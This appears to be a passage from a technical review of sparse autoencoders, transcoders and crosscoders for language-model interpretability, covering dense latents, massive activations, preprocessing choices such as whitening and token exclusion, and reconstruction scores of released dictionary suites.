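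This result may not extend to models with a more dominant PC1, such as Qwen-2.5-7B. In that model, about 27 of the 64 latents active on an ordinary token are at least slightly aligned with PC1. Since Delisle and Tan's dictionaries have at most about a hundred tiles, the average Qwen tile may fire on a quarter of all tokens or more. Many of the model's dense latents could therefore be tiles, which the same classification would test.

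Nullspace latents are the largest class at layer 25, making up 40% of the dense latents. Their encoder vectors lie partly along directions that barely affect the next-token scores the unembedding matrix computes from the final vector. These directions still account for a substantial part of the residual stream's norm. Only about 0.4% of all latents pass the test for this class, and three quarters of those are dense. The test is lenient, because a latent can pass even when most of its encoder vector lies outside these directions.

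Directions that the unembedding ignores can still affect predictions through the final RMSNorm. Adding length in such a direction makes every other component smaller after normalization, which brings the token scores closer together. The prediction becomes less certain, so its entropy rises. To test this, the researchers removed single directions and measured the change in entropy. Removing the directions of one pair lowered the entropy, and the change was much smaller when they kept the RMSNorm scale fixed. Other nullspace latents had almost no effect on entropy.

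Apart from PC1, this class is the most likely to involve outliers. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* proposes that models use outliers to control the scale of the remaining entries, and the entropy pair seems to do something similar. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues also suggest that some nullspace latents may track the signal behind attention sinks, which earlier work found in the same directions. But massive activations occur on only a few tokens, so they would produce a dense latent only if ordinary tokens interfered with it, as seems to happen in GPT-2.

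Position latents have a different cause. The researchers measured them on texts of 1,024 tokens, where a spike on the first token can hardly change a rank correlation. Representing position on every token helps a language model predict text, since a full stop becomes more likely as a sentence gets longer. The paragraph latents were also unaffected by line breaks that the researchers inserted within a paragraph, so they seem to respond to real paragraph boundaries rather than the line-break token.

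Outliers do not explain the two word-related classes either. In early layers, whether a token is a content word predicts the firing of many dense latents with an AUROC of about 0.8. In the last layer, alphabet latents raise or lower the scores of next tokens that begin with a certain letter or letter combination. Most of the 114 alphabet latents are not dense. Those for a single letter, such as T, tend to fire often, while those for a combination, such as "br", fire on under 1% of tokens.

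Context-binding latents are the hardest to interpret. They fire on long stretches of text about one subject, but the subject changes from text to text. In one text, a latent fired on facts about a casino while its opposite fired on the search for a buyer. In another text, the same two latents fired on healthcare and on a press conference.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues tested these pairs by steering. They removed both latents' directions, added one back at twice its earlier strength and let the model continue the text. A second language model judged which latent's examples the continuation resembled more. For the most successful pairs, this judge was undecided in 2–5% of cases when the examples came from the same text and in 53–80% when they came from other texts. The direction may therefore work like a slot that holds the current subject, although it could also represent some general property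 that people find hard to name. Either way, the effect depends on the text, which a constant offset or a first-token spike would not explain.

Across all layers, the six classes cover fewer than half of the dense latents. Coverage is much better in layer 25, where the nullspace and alphabet classes alone account for about 60% of them if the two classes barely overlap. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues suspect that some of the unexplained latents are mixtures of several sparse features rather than single dense ones.

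### The dispute over penalizing dense latents

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to prevent dense latents in JumpReLU dictionaries. The usual sparsity penalty counts the active latents on each token. Averaged over tokens, this count equals Σfᵢ, where fᵢ is the fraction of tokens on which latent i fires. One latent that fires on 50% of tokens therefore costs the same as a hundred latents that each fire on 0.5%. Their modified penalty adds a term that grows with the square of the frequency:

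λ Σᵢ fᵢ (1 + fᵢ/f₀)

With f₀ = 0.1, the hundred rare latents cost 0.525λ together and the dense latent costs 3λ.

In dictionaries of 131,000 latents trained on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the penalty removed nearly all dense latents and left the rest of the frequency distribution almost unchanged. Reconstruction was slightly worse than with the standard penalty at the same sparsity, but compared well with TopK and Gated dictionaries.

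They scored interpretability by how well a language model could predict each latent's activations from a written description. They argued that the average score should give more weight to latents that fire often. Otherwise, a dictionary could score well by having thousands of latents for two-word phrases and a few uninterpretable ones that do all the reconstruction. The new dictionaries tended to have better weighted scores than standard JumpReLU ones, though Gated dictionaries scored best when few latents were active per token.

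A reader commenting on the penalty described in *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* objected that dense latents might be the axes of a subspace that the model uses on most tokens. If so, splitting them into rarer latents could improve interpretability scores while moving the dictionary further from the model's own features. The later experiments make this objection more serious.

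Replacing one latent that fires on 50% of tokens with ten that each fire on 5% reduces the penalty in the formula from 3λ to 0.75λ, so training has a strong incentive to split the latent even if the split corresponds to nothing in the model. Smith and colleagues had listed this possibility among their doubts, and one of them replied that something like this was plausible. Another defended the method, arguing that training procedures can be ad hoc as long as the evaluation measures what matters. The reader answered that interpretability scores do not reliably measure what matters.

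Sun, Stolfo and colleagues had a language model describe a context-binding latent. It gave specific descriptions, such as mentions of a particular band, when the examples came from a single text, but vague ones, such as "lists or enumerations of related items or concepts", when they came from several. A latent like this would score badly on a test that mixes texts, even if the model being studied uses its direction all the time.

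Sun, Stolfo and colleagues present their results as a challenge to penalties of this kind, though Rajamanoharan is an author of both works. Given these results, a penalty might still be right for dense latents that mix unrelated features but wrong for those that track position or entropy.

Another option is to change the training objective to make dense latents easier to interpret. Matryoshka dictionaries train nested groups of latents, and the first group must reconstruct the activation on its own. According to *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, this should protect general concepts. Otherwise, more specific latents tend to break up these concepts by taking over some of their tokens. The post's example is a dense latent in Gemma 2 2B that very noisily tracks prepositions and subordinating conjunctions.

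Google has since adopted both methods. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a large public set of dictionaries for the Gemma 3 models, trained with a Matryoshka objective and an extra penalty on latents that fire often. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* states that the penalty "prevented the formation of high-frequency features", so the absence of dense latents from these dictionaries is not evidence that Gemma 3 lacks dense features. If Gemma 3 has a dense subspace like the one in Gemma 2 2B, the dictionaries must either divide it among rarer latents or leave part of it out of the reconstruction. Measuring their reconstruction error within that subspace would show which.

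## Transcoders and crosscoders

A transcoder reads one vector and predicts another, so outliers can affect its input and its target separately. The architecture suggests that constant offsets can leave latents dead at almost any layer, while massive activations should cause trouble mainly at the few layers that write or erase them. None of the transcoder work discussed below tests these predictions directly, partly because the training recipes leave out tokens with massive activations. Delisle and Tan tested crosscoders, and their results resemble those for autoencoders. Almost none of the most important latents recur across seeds unless training leaves out PC1.

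### How the designs differ

As McDougall and colleagues define it, a transcoder computes

z = φ(W_enc x + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec

where x is the normalized vector that an MLP receives and ŷ is an estimate of that MLP's output y. Training minimizes ‖y − ŷ‖². Once a researcher fixes the model's attention patterns, the direct effect of one transcoder latent on another is linear, which makes it practical to trace a computation through several layers.

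A skip transcoder adds W_skip x to its output, where x is the input and W_skip is a learned matrix. The latents then don't have to represent the linear part of the MLP's computation. McDougall and colleagues found that this lowers the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) at a given number of active latents.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has an encoder at every layer, and each latent can contribute to the outputs of its own MLP and all later ones. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, write the estimate for layer l as

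ŷₗ = Σₘ W_{m→l} zₘ, summed over all layers m ≤ l.

A crosscoder uses one set of latents for several sets of activations. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the design in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a note they describe as preliminary. In the simplest form, the encoder reads a token's activations from two layers or two models, joined into one vector, and the decoder rebuilds both. McDougall and colleagues also trained "weakly causal" crosscoders, where each latent reads a single layer and can help rebuild only that layer and later ones.

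### Outliers in a transcoder's input

RMSNorm gives every token's vector the same length, apart from the learned gains, so a first-token vector that was 100 times as long as the others becomes only as long as the rest. In the spike model from the theory section, with a spike on one token in 128, normalization lowers the spike direction's share of the variance from 98.7% to 0.8%.

Delisle and Tan measured a similar drop in Pythia-160M. PC1 holds 64% of the variance in the last layer's output but only 6% after the final normalization, compared with about 4% in untrained copies of the model. The final normalization comes before the unembedding rather than an MLP, so this result is only indirect evidence about transcoder inputs.

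Normalization has much less effect on a constant offset. If every token has the same large offset, RMSNorm divides every token by nearly the same number, so the ratio of the mean to the spread hardly changes. Simon and colleagues measured γ after per-token LayerNorm and still found a value of about 15 in AlphaFold3. Their experiments used autoencoders, but their formulas for initial deaths depend only on the encoder and its input, so they should also hold for a transcoder that starts with random encoder directions and zero biases.

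The model's learned gains can remove an offset before the transcoder reads it, as they do in the birdsong model Bird-MAE.

If the gains don't remove the offset, mean-centering needs a small change. An autoencoder can use one bias for both input and output, but a transcoder's input and target have different means. Since

W_enc(x − μ) = W_enc x − W_enc μ,

starting b_enc at −W_enc μ centers the input, and b_dec can start at the mean of the target. McDougall and colleagues start both biases at zero. The CLT of Zhuo and colleagues has no biases at all, so it must use latents to reproduce the mean of an MLP's output. If that mean is large, some of those latents will probably be dense. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes a software library for training CLTs, does include an output bias in its definition of a standard transcoder.

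### Outliers in a transcoder's target

A transcoder's target is only what one MLP adds to the residual stream. If the MLP in layer 2 of a 32-layer model writes a massive activation and the MLP in layer 31 erases it, the activation is present in the stream after every layer from 2 to 30. With one residual-stream autoencoder per layer, 29 of the 32 would have to reproduce it. Only two of the 32 transcoders, those for layers 2 and 31, would have it in their targets.

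This is a best case. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, the spike builds up in more than one stage, so more than one early MLP may contribute to it. If an attention block writes part of the spike, that part isn't in any transcoder's target.

At the layers that do write or erase a spike, a transcoder could have the same problems as an autoencoder. Its FVU would mostly measure how well it predicts the spike. Several latents could also tile the spike, because the construction for tiles depends on the target and the decoder. The encoder only has to detect the tokens that spike, which should be easy because they have a large component along one fixed direction.

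A skip transcoder might avoid tiling even there. The MLP's response to that component is quadratic, but a linear map fits it just as well if nearly every token has either none of the component or about the same large amount. W_skip could then produce the whole spike without any latents.

### Errors by layer in released transcoders

Measuring FVU and content FVU at each layer, with the first token included, could test these predictions. A layer that writes a spike should have a low FVU and a much higher content FVU, while the two should be close in the middle layers.

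Zhuo and colleagues report errors by layer for CLTs trained on the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base. When every layer had 10 active latents per token, FVU was about 5–12% in the first few layers, above 40% in layers 15 to 19, and below 4% in the last layer. The largest spikes can't explain this pattern, even though spikes written early and erased late could produce low errors at both ends of the model. Zhuo and colleagues discarded every token whose vector was more than 20 times the average length at any layer, in both training and evaluation, and nearly all of these were first tokens. The results therefore neither support nor refute the argument from the architecture.

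The evaluations in *Gemma Scope 2* have a similar limitation because they exclude special tokens, including the one that starts each sequence. Their transcoder comparison also measures the benefit of skip connections rather than differences between layers.

The released weights would allow a better test. For one combination of size and sparsity, McDougall and colleagues trained both residual-stream autoencoders and transcoders from several seeds, at four depths between 25% and 85% of the way through each model. If the argument is right, PC1 should make the top autoencoder latents less reproducible at these depths but have little effect on the transcoder latents. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses per-layer transcoders for Qwen-3, with 163,840 latents each. These could be used to measure the missing content FVU for a family of models where PC1 is often extreme.

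### Scaling the layers of a cross-layer transcoder

A CLT's loss adds up the squared errors from all layers, so layers with larger outputs contribute more to it. Both recipes therefore rescale each layer separately. McDougall and colleagues set the mean squared norm to 1, while Zhuo and colleagues set the mean norm to √d, where d is the number of coordinates.

Neither method changes the spike's share of the variance within a layer, because each divides all the layer's tokens by a single number. But the choice of method affects how much that layer counts in the total. The table shows the spike model when one token in 128 has an activation vector 100 times as long as the others. Each entry is a contribution to the layer's mean squared length, scaled so that a layer without spikes totals 1.

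| Scaling rule | From spikes | From ordinary tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Equal mean squared norm | 0.99 | 0.013 |
| Equal mean norm | 24.8 | 0.32 |

If layers are scaled to have equal mean squared norms, ordinary tokens at a spiking layer get about 1% of the weight they get at other layers. If layers are scaled to have equal mean norms instead, these tokens keep a third of their weight, but the spikes add as much to the total as 25 other layers. Zhuo and colleagues' reason for discarding tokens with very large norms is that such tokens would destabilize training.

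Their selection rule could make the problem worse if they kept those tokens. It ranks the latents of all layers together, by activation times decoder length, and keeps the top 360 for each token. Delisle and Tan's autoencoders used nearly all their active latents on PC1 when a token spiked. Because all layers share the 360 places, latents that write a spike at one layer could leave fewer places for the other layers. A CLT could also use the same latents to add the spike in early layers and remove it in late ones.

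### Error nodes in attribution graphs

The main use of CLTs is to trace how a model reaches a prediction. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) does this with a replacement model, in which a CLT replaces the MLPs. The result is an attribution graph. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active latents and the predicted token, and its edges are the direct effects of one node on another.

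The CLT's estimates are imperfect, so each layer and token position also has an error node, which contributes the difference y − ŷ. The software package *circuit-tracer* also treats error nodes as sources of influence, along with latents and input tokens. An error node can't be broken down further, so a graph that depends heavily on error nodes explains little.

Zhuo and colleagues measure this dependence with a replacement score:

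1. Take the absolute effect of every node on every other node.
2. Divide the effects that arrive at each node by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
3. Multiply these fractions along each path to the predicted token, and add up the paths from each source.
4. The score is the share of influence that starts at input tokens rather than error nodes.

Over 100 prompts, their best CLT averaged 0.617, so about 38% of the influence came from error nodes.

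Dropping first tokens from training should affect these graphs, because every prompt still has a first token and the CLT never learned to write the spike there. If the spike has a length of 2,600 and the CLT's estimate supplies only 100 of it, the error node must supply the other 2,500. That node could then dominate the influence on later latents at the first position.

The effect on the replacement score may still be small. Heads that use the first token as a sink copy almost no information from it, so latents at that position may have little influence on the prediction. The spike mainly affects where heads attend, and a graph that holds attention patterns fixed leaves this out. A CLT could therefore score well even if running it without error nodes would destroy the attention sinks. Zhuo and colleagues average the scores over whole graphs, so we can't tell from their results how much of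 the error influence comes from the first position.

### The crosscoder experiment

A crosscoder on the residual stream lacks this protection because it has to reconstruct the spike in every set of activations that contains it. Delisle and Tan trained TopK crosscoders with 8,192 latents on four pairs of activation sets from Pythia-1.4B, using three seeds and about three million tokens. They ranked latents by how much removing each one increased the reconstruction error. The table shows the percentage of the top 50 latents that also appeared in a crosscoder trained with another seed.

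| Activation pair | Standard | Random direction bypassed in each set | Separate output scales | PC1 bypassed in each set | One joint PC1 bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of layer 12 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 91.3 | 92.3 |
| Same, with PC1 doubled in one copy | 3.7 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 83.0 | 81.7 |
| Layers 12 and 16 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 93.0 | 92.7 |
| Layer 12 midway through and after the model's training | 2.7 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 93.0 | 92.7 |

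The random-direction control shows that the benefit comes from PC1, not from storing an extra number for each set. As expected, separate scales don't help, because they leave PC1's share of the variance in each set unchanged.

Bypassing a single direction of the joined vectors works about as well as bypassing one in each set. This makes sense if the spikes fall on the same tokens in both sets and have nearly constant sizes. If the spike is Mv in the first set and M′v′ in the second, the two together always shift the joined vector along the direction (Mv, M′v′), so one number is enough to describe the shift.

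As with autoencoders, bypassing PC1 mainly changes the top of the ranking. Among all active latents, 60–73% had a match in standard crosscoders and 66–72% had one with PC1 bypassed in each set. Latents that rebuild PC1 tend to rank higher because the ranking uses squared error and PC1 holds most of the variance. The experiment therefore shows that the latents most important for reconstruction are unstable, but it doesn't measure their effect on the language model's predictions.

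Bypass also lowered content FVU by 21–31%, far more than the 1.6% for an autoencoder on the same model. Some of this difference may be due to the training setup. Two copies of layer 12 contain no more information than one, so a crosscoder should reconstruct them about as well as an autoencoder would. Yet the standard crosscoder had a content FVU of 0.366, compared with about 0.22 for the autoencoder. The crosscoders were trained on less data and with rescaled inputs, so they may have been further from their best solution than the autoencoder was from its own.

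### Latents that belong to only one model

Researchers also use crosscoders to find differences between two models, by looking for latents that write to only one of them. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) reports that these exclusive latents tend to be dense and hard to interpret. Outliers are a possible cause, since an outlier much larger in one model could look like a feature the other lacks.

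Delisle and Tan's results are only slightly relevant here. They counted a latent as exclusive to one set if its decoder vector for that set had more than 90% of the combined length of its two decoder vectors. TopK crosscoders had no exclusive latents on any of the four pairs. ReLU crosscoders had some, depending on how the sparsity penalty measured decoder length. If a latent's two decoder vectors both have length 1, their joint length is √2, so a penalty on joint length rises from about 1.41 to 2 when the latent is split into two exclusive ones. A penalty on the sum of the two lengths is 2 either way, so it doesn't discourage splitting.

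Only the second version produced exclusive latents. With about 63 active latents per token, these latents made up 0.02% of the dictionary for layer 12 and 1.07% for layer 16. With a much weaker penalty and about 2,700 active latents, the shares rose to 7% and 21%.

Neither version produced exclusive latents when the two sets differed only in the size of PC1. But doubling PC1 is a weak test, because a latent that follows the doubling has two thirds of its decoder length in the second set, well below the 90% needed to count as exclusive. Such a latent would pass 90% only if PC1 were more than nine times as large in one set as in the other, or missing from one of them.

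## Normalization, whitening and token exclusion, compared on new and released dictionaries

Mean-centering and PC1 bypass each target one kind of outlier, but researchers who release dictionaries more often rescale the activations or exclude some tokens. None of these steps works for every model. Dropping the first token of each text removes the dominant direction in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B but hardly affects Qwen-2.5-7B. Whitening greatly improves reconstruction of the content in Qwen but makes almost no difference in the other models tested. In most released dictionaries, the usual score is now close to the content error, although in Gemma Scope 2 the score is about half the content error.

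### What each step changes

The table describes seven common steps. Standardization and whitening include subtracting the activation mean, and the other five do not.

| Step | Constant offset | Massive activation | Rotation symmetry | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide all activations by one number | γ unchanged | w₁ unchanged | Kept | Changes scale relative to any sparsity penalty |
| Divide each token by its norm | Nearly unchanged | Cut to the length of other tokens | Kept | Errors count relative to token length |
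| LayerNorm on each token | Nearly unchanged | Cut to the length of other tokens | Kept only for rotations that fix the all-ones direction | Errors count relative to token length |
| Standardize each coordinate | Removed | Reduced if it lies on a few coordinates | Lost | Errors on high-variance coordinates count less |
| PCA whitening | Removed | Variance cut to that of other directions | Kept | Errors along high-variance components count less, if measured in the whitened space |
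| Drop the first token | Unchanged | Removed at that position only | Kept | First tokens don't count |
| Drop long tokens | Unchanged | Removed at any position | Kept | Long tokens don't count |

Massive activations can distort normalization that divides all activations by a single number. Suppose one token in 128 has an activation vector 100 times as long as the others, and we scale the activations to a mean squared length of 1. Ordinary tokens then have a length of only 0.11. Their squared errors shrink with the square of this length, while an L1 penalty shrinks in proportion to it, so the penalty becomes about nine times as strong relative to the error on those tokens. A penalty on the number of active latents doesn't shrink at all and becomes about 79 times as strong. Tuning the penalty for each layer corrects this, but a setting copied from a layer without massive activations would make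 the dictionary far too sparse.

The average that LayerNorm subtracts is taken over a single token's coordinates, so it differs from the activation mean, which averages each coordinate across tokens. If one of 1,024 coordinates is always 1,000 and the others are near zero, LayerNorm's average is about 1, and subtracting it leaves about 999 in the outlier coordinate. Mean-centering would subtract the full 1,000.

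The order of centering and normalization also matters. If every token has a shared offset of length 1,000 and a varying part of length 10, dividing by the norm first shrinks the varying part to a length of about 0.01, while centering first gives it a length of 1 after division.

Whitening keeps the spike but makes it small relative to the token's length. A spike that occurs on a fraction p of tokens has a height of about 1/√p after whitening, whatever its original size. If it occurs on one token in 128, its whitened height is about 11. An ordinary token in a model with 4,096 coordinates has a whitened length of about √4,096 = 64, so the spike adds only about one unit to the length of the tokens that carry it.

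### LayerNorm and standardization against dead latents

Simon and colleagues tested LayerNorm on layer 24 of the protein model ESM3, scaling each normalized vector to length √d. About 20% of latents were dead after training, compared with 75% without preprocessing, 25% with AuxK and almost none with mean-centering. Yet the LayerNorm dictionary captured fewer biological concepts than the one without preprocessing, so counting live latents is a poor substitute for directly testing what they represent.

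The improvement must arise during training, because token length has no effect on initial deaths. LayerNorm also limits the length of the mean to √d, so the bias may have to move much less.

On artificial data with a γ of 40, LayerNorm did not prevent dead latents, and the dictionary recovered the true directions less well than without preprocessing. Simon and colleagues leave open how LayerNorm would perform on models whose token activation vectors differ greatly in length.

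On Evo1, 73% of latents start dead even after mean-centering. Per-coordinate standardization reduces this to 49%, and whitening reduces it to zero. Standardization is less effective because it leaves the correlations between coordinates intact.

Standardization should work better on the massive activations of language models, which usually lie on a few coordinates. If m coordinates out of d spike together and the rest are uncorrelated, the spike direction keeps about m/d of the variance after standardization. For two coordinates out of 4,096, this is about 0.05%.

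### Whitening and bypass on Qwen-2.5-7B

Delisle and Tan compared several steps using TopK dictionaries with the same size and training schedule, averaged over three seeds. They undid each step before measuring the error, so all results are in the model's original units. Bypass had 63 active latents plus the stored PC1 value, to match the 64 latents of the standard dictionary. The results for Qwen-2.5-7B differed most:

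| Method | FVU | Content FVU | Language model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.00040 | 0.323 | 2.505 |
| PC1 bypass | 0.00025 | 0.202 | 2.465 |
| Whitening | 0.00096 | 0.196 | 2.465 |
| LayerNorm | 0.00059 | 0.474 | 2.656 |
| Trained without long tokens | 0.315 | 253 | 2.866 |

Whitening lowered content error by 39.4% and bypass by 37.6%, but it raised total error to 2.4 times the standard value. Variance outside PC1 makes up about 0.12% of the total variance in this sample, so by the FVU decomposition in the theory section, a content FVU of 0.196 contributes only 0.00024 to total FVU. The remaining 0.00072, three quarters of the error, must lie along PC1.

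This error seems to do little harm, because the language model predicts text as well with the whitened dictionary as with bypass. Whitening is worse than the standard dictionary by total FVU, but better by both other measures.

Whitening and bypass may do equally well because the whitening was only partial. Delisle and Tan divide each principal component by √(λᵢ + ε), where λᵢ is the component's variance and ε, set to a ten-thousandth of PC1's variance, prevents division by very small numbers. In Qwen, however, ε is about 320 times the average variance of the other 3,583 components. Most of them are therefore divided by almost the same number, √ε, and keep their relative sizes. The whitening mainly shrinks PC1, which bypass removes.

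The differences were much smaller in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B. Bypass, whitening and LayerNorm each changed content error by less than 2% compared with the standard dictionary. Whitening lowered content error slightly in GPT-2 and Pythia but raised it in Gemma, and it increased total error by 5% to 13% in all three. Combining LayerNorm with bypass was worse than bypass alone in GPT-2 and Pythia. These results concern only reconstruction, so they don't show whether whitening makes the most important latents as reproducible as bypass does.

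### Why two methods fail on Qwen

LayerNorm raised Qwen's content error by 47%. Delisle and Tan tried training without tokens whose activations were more than ten times the median distance from the activation mean. This also failed, even when they tested the dictionary only on the kind of tokens it was trained on. The table gives content FVU on the tokens below that cutoff.

| Model | Standard | PC1 bypass | Trained without long tokens | Whitening |
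|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.136 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.134 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.229 | 0.227 | 0.228 | 0.227 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.198 | 0.196 | 0.195 | 0.200 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.278 | 0.236 | 0.343 | 0.228 |

In the first three models, leaving out long tokens worked about as well as bypass. In Qwen, it was 23% worse than doing nothing.

A badly placed center could explain both failures. The dictionaries use the mean of all training activations as their center, which massive activations pull away from ordinary tokens. On Qwen tokens below the cutoff, the standard dictionary's content FVU is 20.6 times its total FVU. Since the error along PC1 is negligible, the average squared distance from the center must be about 20 times as large along PC1 as in all other directions combined.

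The spike model can produce this pattern even if ordinary tokens do not vary along PC1. If about 2.4% of tokens carry the spike, subtracting the mean gives every ordinary token a constant offset more than four times as long as its content. LayerNorm then scales the token mostly by the length of this offset, so the content has less than a quarter of the normalized length. The offset remains even when the long tokens that caused it are removed from training.

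In GPT-2, the same calculation gives an offset only two thirds as long as the content, and neither method does much harm there. This could also explain why an ordinary Qwen token uses about 27 latents that are at least slightly aligned with PC1. Computing the mean after removing long tokens, or using the geometric median, should remove most of the offset. The comparison includes neither, so this explanation is untested.

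### Whitening and interpretability

Better reconstruction and better latents can be separate goals. Saraswatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, trained dictionaries with and without whitening on middle layers of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens for each. They scored the dictionaries on SAEBench, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders. The table shows scores averaged over both models, two dictionary sizes and several sparsity levels. Higher is better on every measure.

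| Measure | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving the model's predictions | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Probing with one latent | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Removing a spurious correlation | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Disrupting only one class | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

In the fourth test, researchers remove latents linked to a misleading cue, such as gender in a profession classifier, and check whether the classifier stops relying on it. In the fifth, they remove latents linked to one class and check that predictions for the other classes stay the same.

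Whitening raised probing accuracy by about 5.5 percentage points for both kinds of dictionary. On the last two tests, it brought ReLU dictionaries closer to TopK dictionaries but not past them, and it had no statistically significant effect on TopK itself. On one of these tests, the ReLU score rose by 372%, from 0.021 to 0.098, but an ordinary TopK dictionary already scored 0.141.

Removing massive activations probably does not explain the probing gain. Delisle and Tan also tested classifiers that use a single latent. In Pythia-160M, these classifiers had an average accuracy of 55.6% with a standard dictionary and 55.5% with PC1 bypass. In Gemma-2-2B, they averaged 59.2% with a standard dictionary and 58.5% with PC1 bypass. The tasks and layers differ from those in SAEBench, but the models are the same. If removing PC1 doesn't help, the gain from whitening more likely comes from rescaling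 the other components.

Whitening gives low-variance directions more weight in the reconstruction loss only if the loss compares whitened vectors. Saraswatula and Klindt describe a procedure that undoes the whitening before computing the reconstruction loss and applies only the sparsity penalty in the whitened space. Errors in the original high-variance directions should then still dominate the reconstruction loss.

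Yet they also suggest that whitening gives every direction equal importance and may waste capacity on noise, which is more consistent with computing the loss in the whitened space. The two versions of the loss could favour quite different latents, so anyone reproducing the result should check which one the code uses.

### Dropping the first token

Excluding the first token is the simplest remedy when massive activations occur only at that position. Delisle and Tan recomputed PC1 after excluding the first position, and again after excluding special tokens, such as the one that marks the start of a text. The table gives PC1's share of the variance in texts of up to 128 tokens.

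| Model | All tokens | Without the first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |

The method works in GPT-2 and Llama but not in Pythia or Qwen, where PC1 still dominates the other tokens. In Gemma-2-2B, with texts of up to 512 tokens, dropping special tokens lowered PC1's share from 71% to 12%. Dropping the first position changed nothing, possibly because padding had moved the start token away from position zero. Identifying tokens by type is therefore safer than identifying them by their place in an array.

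Omitting the start token can also change the result. In Llama without a start token, PC1 held 98.2% of the variance and still held 91.3% after the first position was dropped, so massive activations apparently occur at later positions too. In Gemma, omitting the start token lowered PC1's share to 8.8% even with no positions dropped. An exclusion rule tested with one tokenizer setting may therefore fail with another.

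Using longer texts makes massive activations rarer without excluding any tokens. Delisle and Tan tested this on a released dictionary for layer 6 of Pythia-160M, with 32,768 latents of which 32 are active per token:

| Tokens per text | w₁ | FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 87.6% | 0.024 | 0.194 |
| 512 | 66.6% | 0.063 | 0.189 |
| 2,049 | 33.0% | 0.119 | 0.178 |

Every row uses the same dictionary, but its FVU rises fivefold from the shortest texts to the longest, while its content FVU falls slightly. Two papers could therefore report very different FVUs for the same dictionary just because they cut their texts to different lengths.

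These figures also fit the spike model well. If each text has a fixed number of spikes, quadrupling the text length should divide the ratio of PC1's variance to all other variance by four. The measured ratios are 7.1, 2.0 and 0.49. Excluding the first position from the 128-token texts lowered w₁ only to 80%, so some of the spikes occur at later positions.

### What happens on the excluded tokens

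Filtering by length catches spikes at any position, but the dictionary never learns to reconstruct the removed tokens. When Delisle and Tan used the filtered dictionaries on every token, prediction loss rose from 4.11 with the standard dictionary to 5.32 in GPT-2, and from 3.04 to 3.77 in Gemma-2-2B. The reconstruction errors were very large, with a content FVU of 77 in GPT-2 and 24 in Gemma.

Anyone inserting such a dictionary into a model should therefore pass the excluded tokens through unchanged. This leaves those tokens unexplained, whereas a dictionary with PC1 bypass still describes everything in them except the PC1 component.

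The cutoff also has to suit the layer. Massive activations stay roughly the same size through the middle of a model while ordinary vectors can grow, so a rule such as "20 times the median" may catch these tokens in earlier layers but miss them in later ones. This happened in the dictionaries for Qwen3-8B-Base discussed below. Zhuo and colleagues avoided the problem by discarding a token at every layer if it exceeded the cutoff at any layer.

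### Recipes and scores of released dictionaries

Large public dictionaries use several of these methods. Gao and colleagues subtract the mean of each GPT-2 activation vector's coordinates and divide the result by its norm before encoding and computing errors. Gemma Scope, Llama Scope (a set of dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B) and Gemma Scope 2 (by McDougall and colleagues) exclude start, end and padding tokens. Gemma Scope 2 also rescales the activations of each layer by a single number.

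*Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes dictionaries for Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, including mixture-of-experts models. Alibaba Cloud reports 14 sets for seven models, with the dictionaries trained on 0.5 billion tokens sampled from the models' pretraining data. According to Delisle and Tan, the training excluded activations with extreme norms, but the cutoff is not public.

They measured content FVU and total FVU for these dictionaries on Wikipedia text cut to 128 tokens, following each suite's rules for normalization and excluded tokens. A ratio of 1 between the two means that PC1 has no effect on the score.

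| Dictionaries | Model measured | Median ratio | Range of ratios | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's, in normalized units | GPT-2 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 0.15–0.18 |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 1.05 | 1.04–1.56 | 0.13–0.39 |
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.02 | 1.02–1.06 | 0.32–0.44 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 1B | 2.1 | 1.35–2.20 | 0.11–0.36 |
| *Qwen-Scope*, all tokens | Qwen3-8B-Base | 98.8 | 4.0–220 | 0.25–243 |
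| *Qwen-Scope*, without tokens above 10 times the median norm | Qwen3-8B-Base | 1.03 | 1.02–1.09 | 0.21–0.34 |

A low ratio means that the total score is close to the content error, which can still be large. Llama Scope has the lowest median ratio but misses 32% to 44% of the content variance. The content errors are not a ranking of the suites by quality either, because Llama Scope's dictionaries use about 30 to 35 active latents per token, fewer than many of the others.

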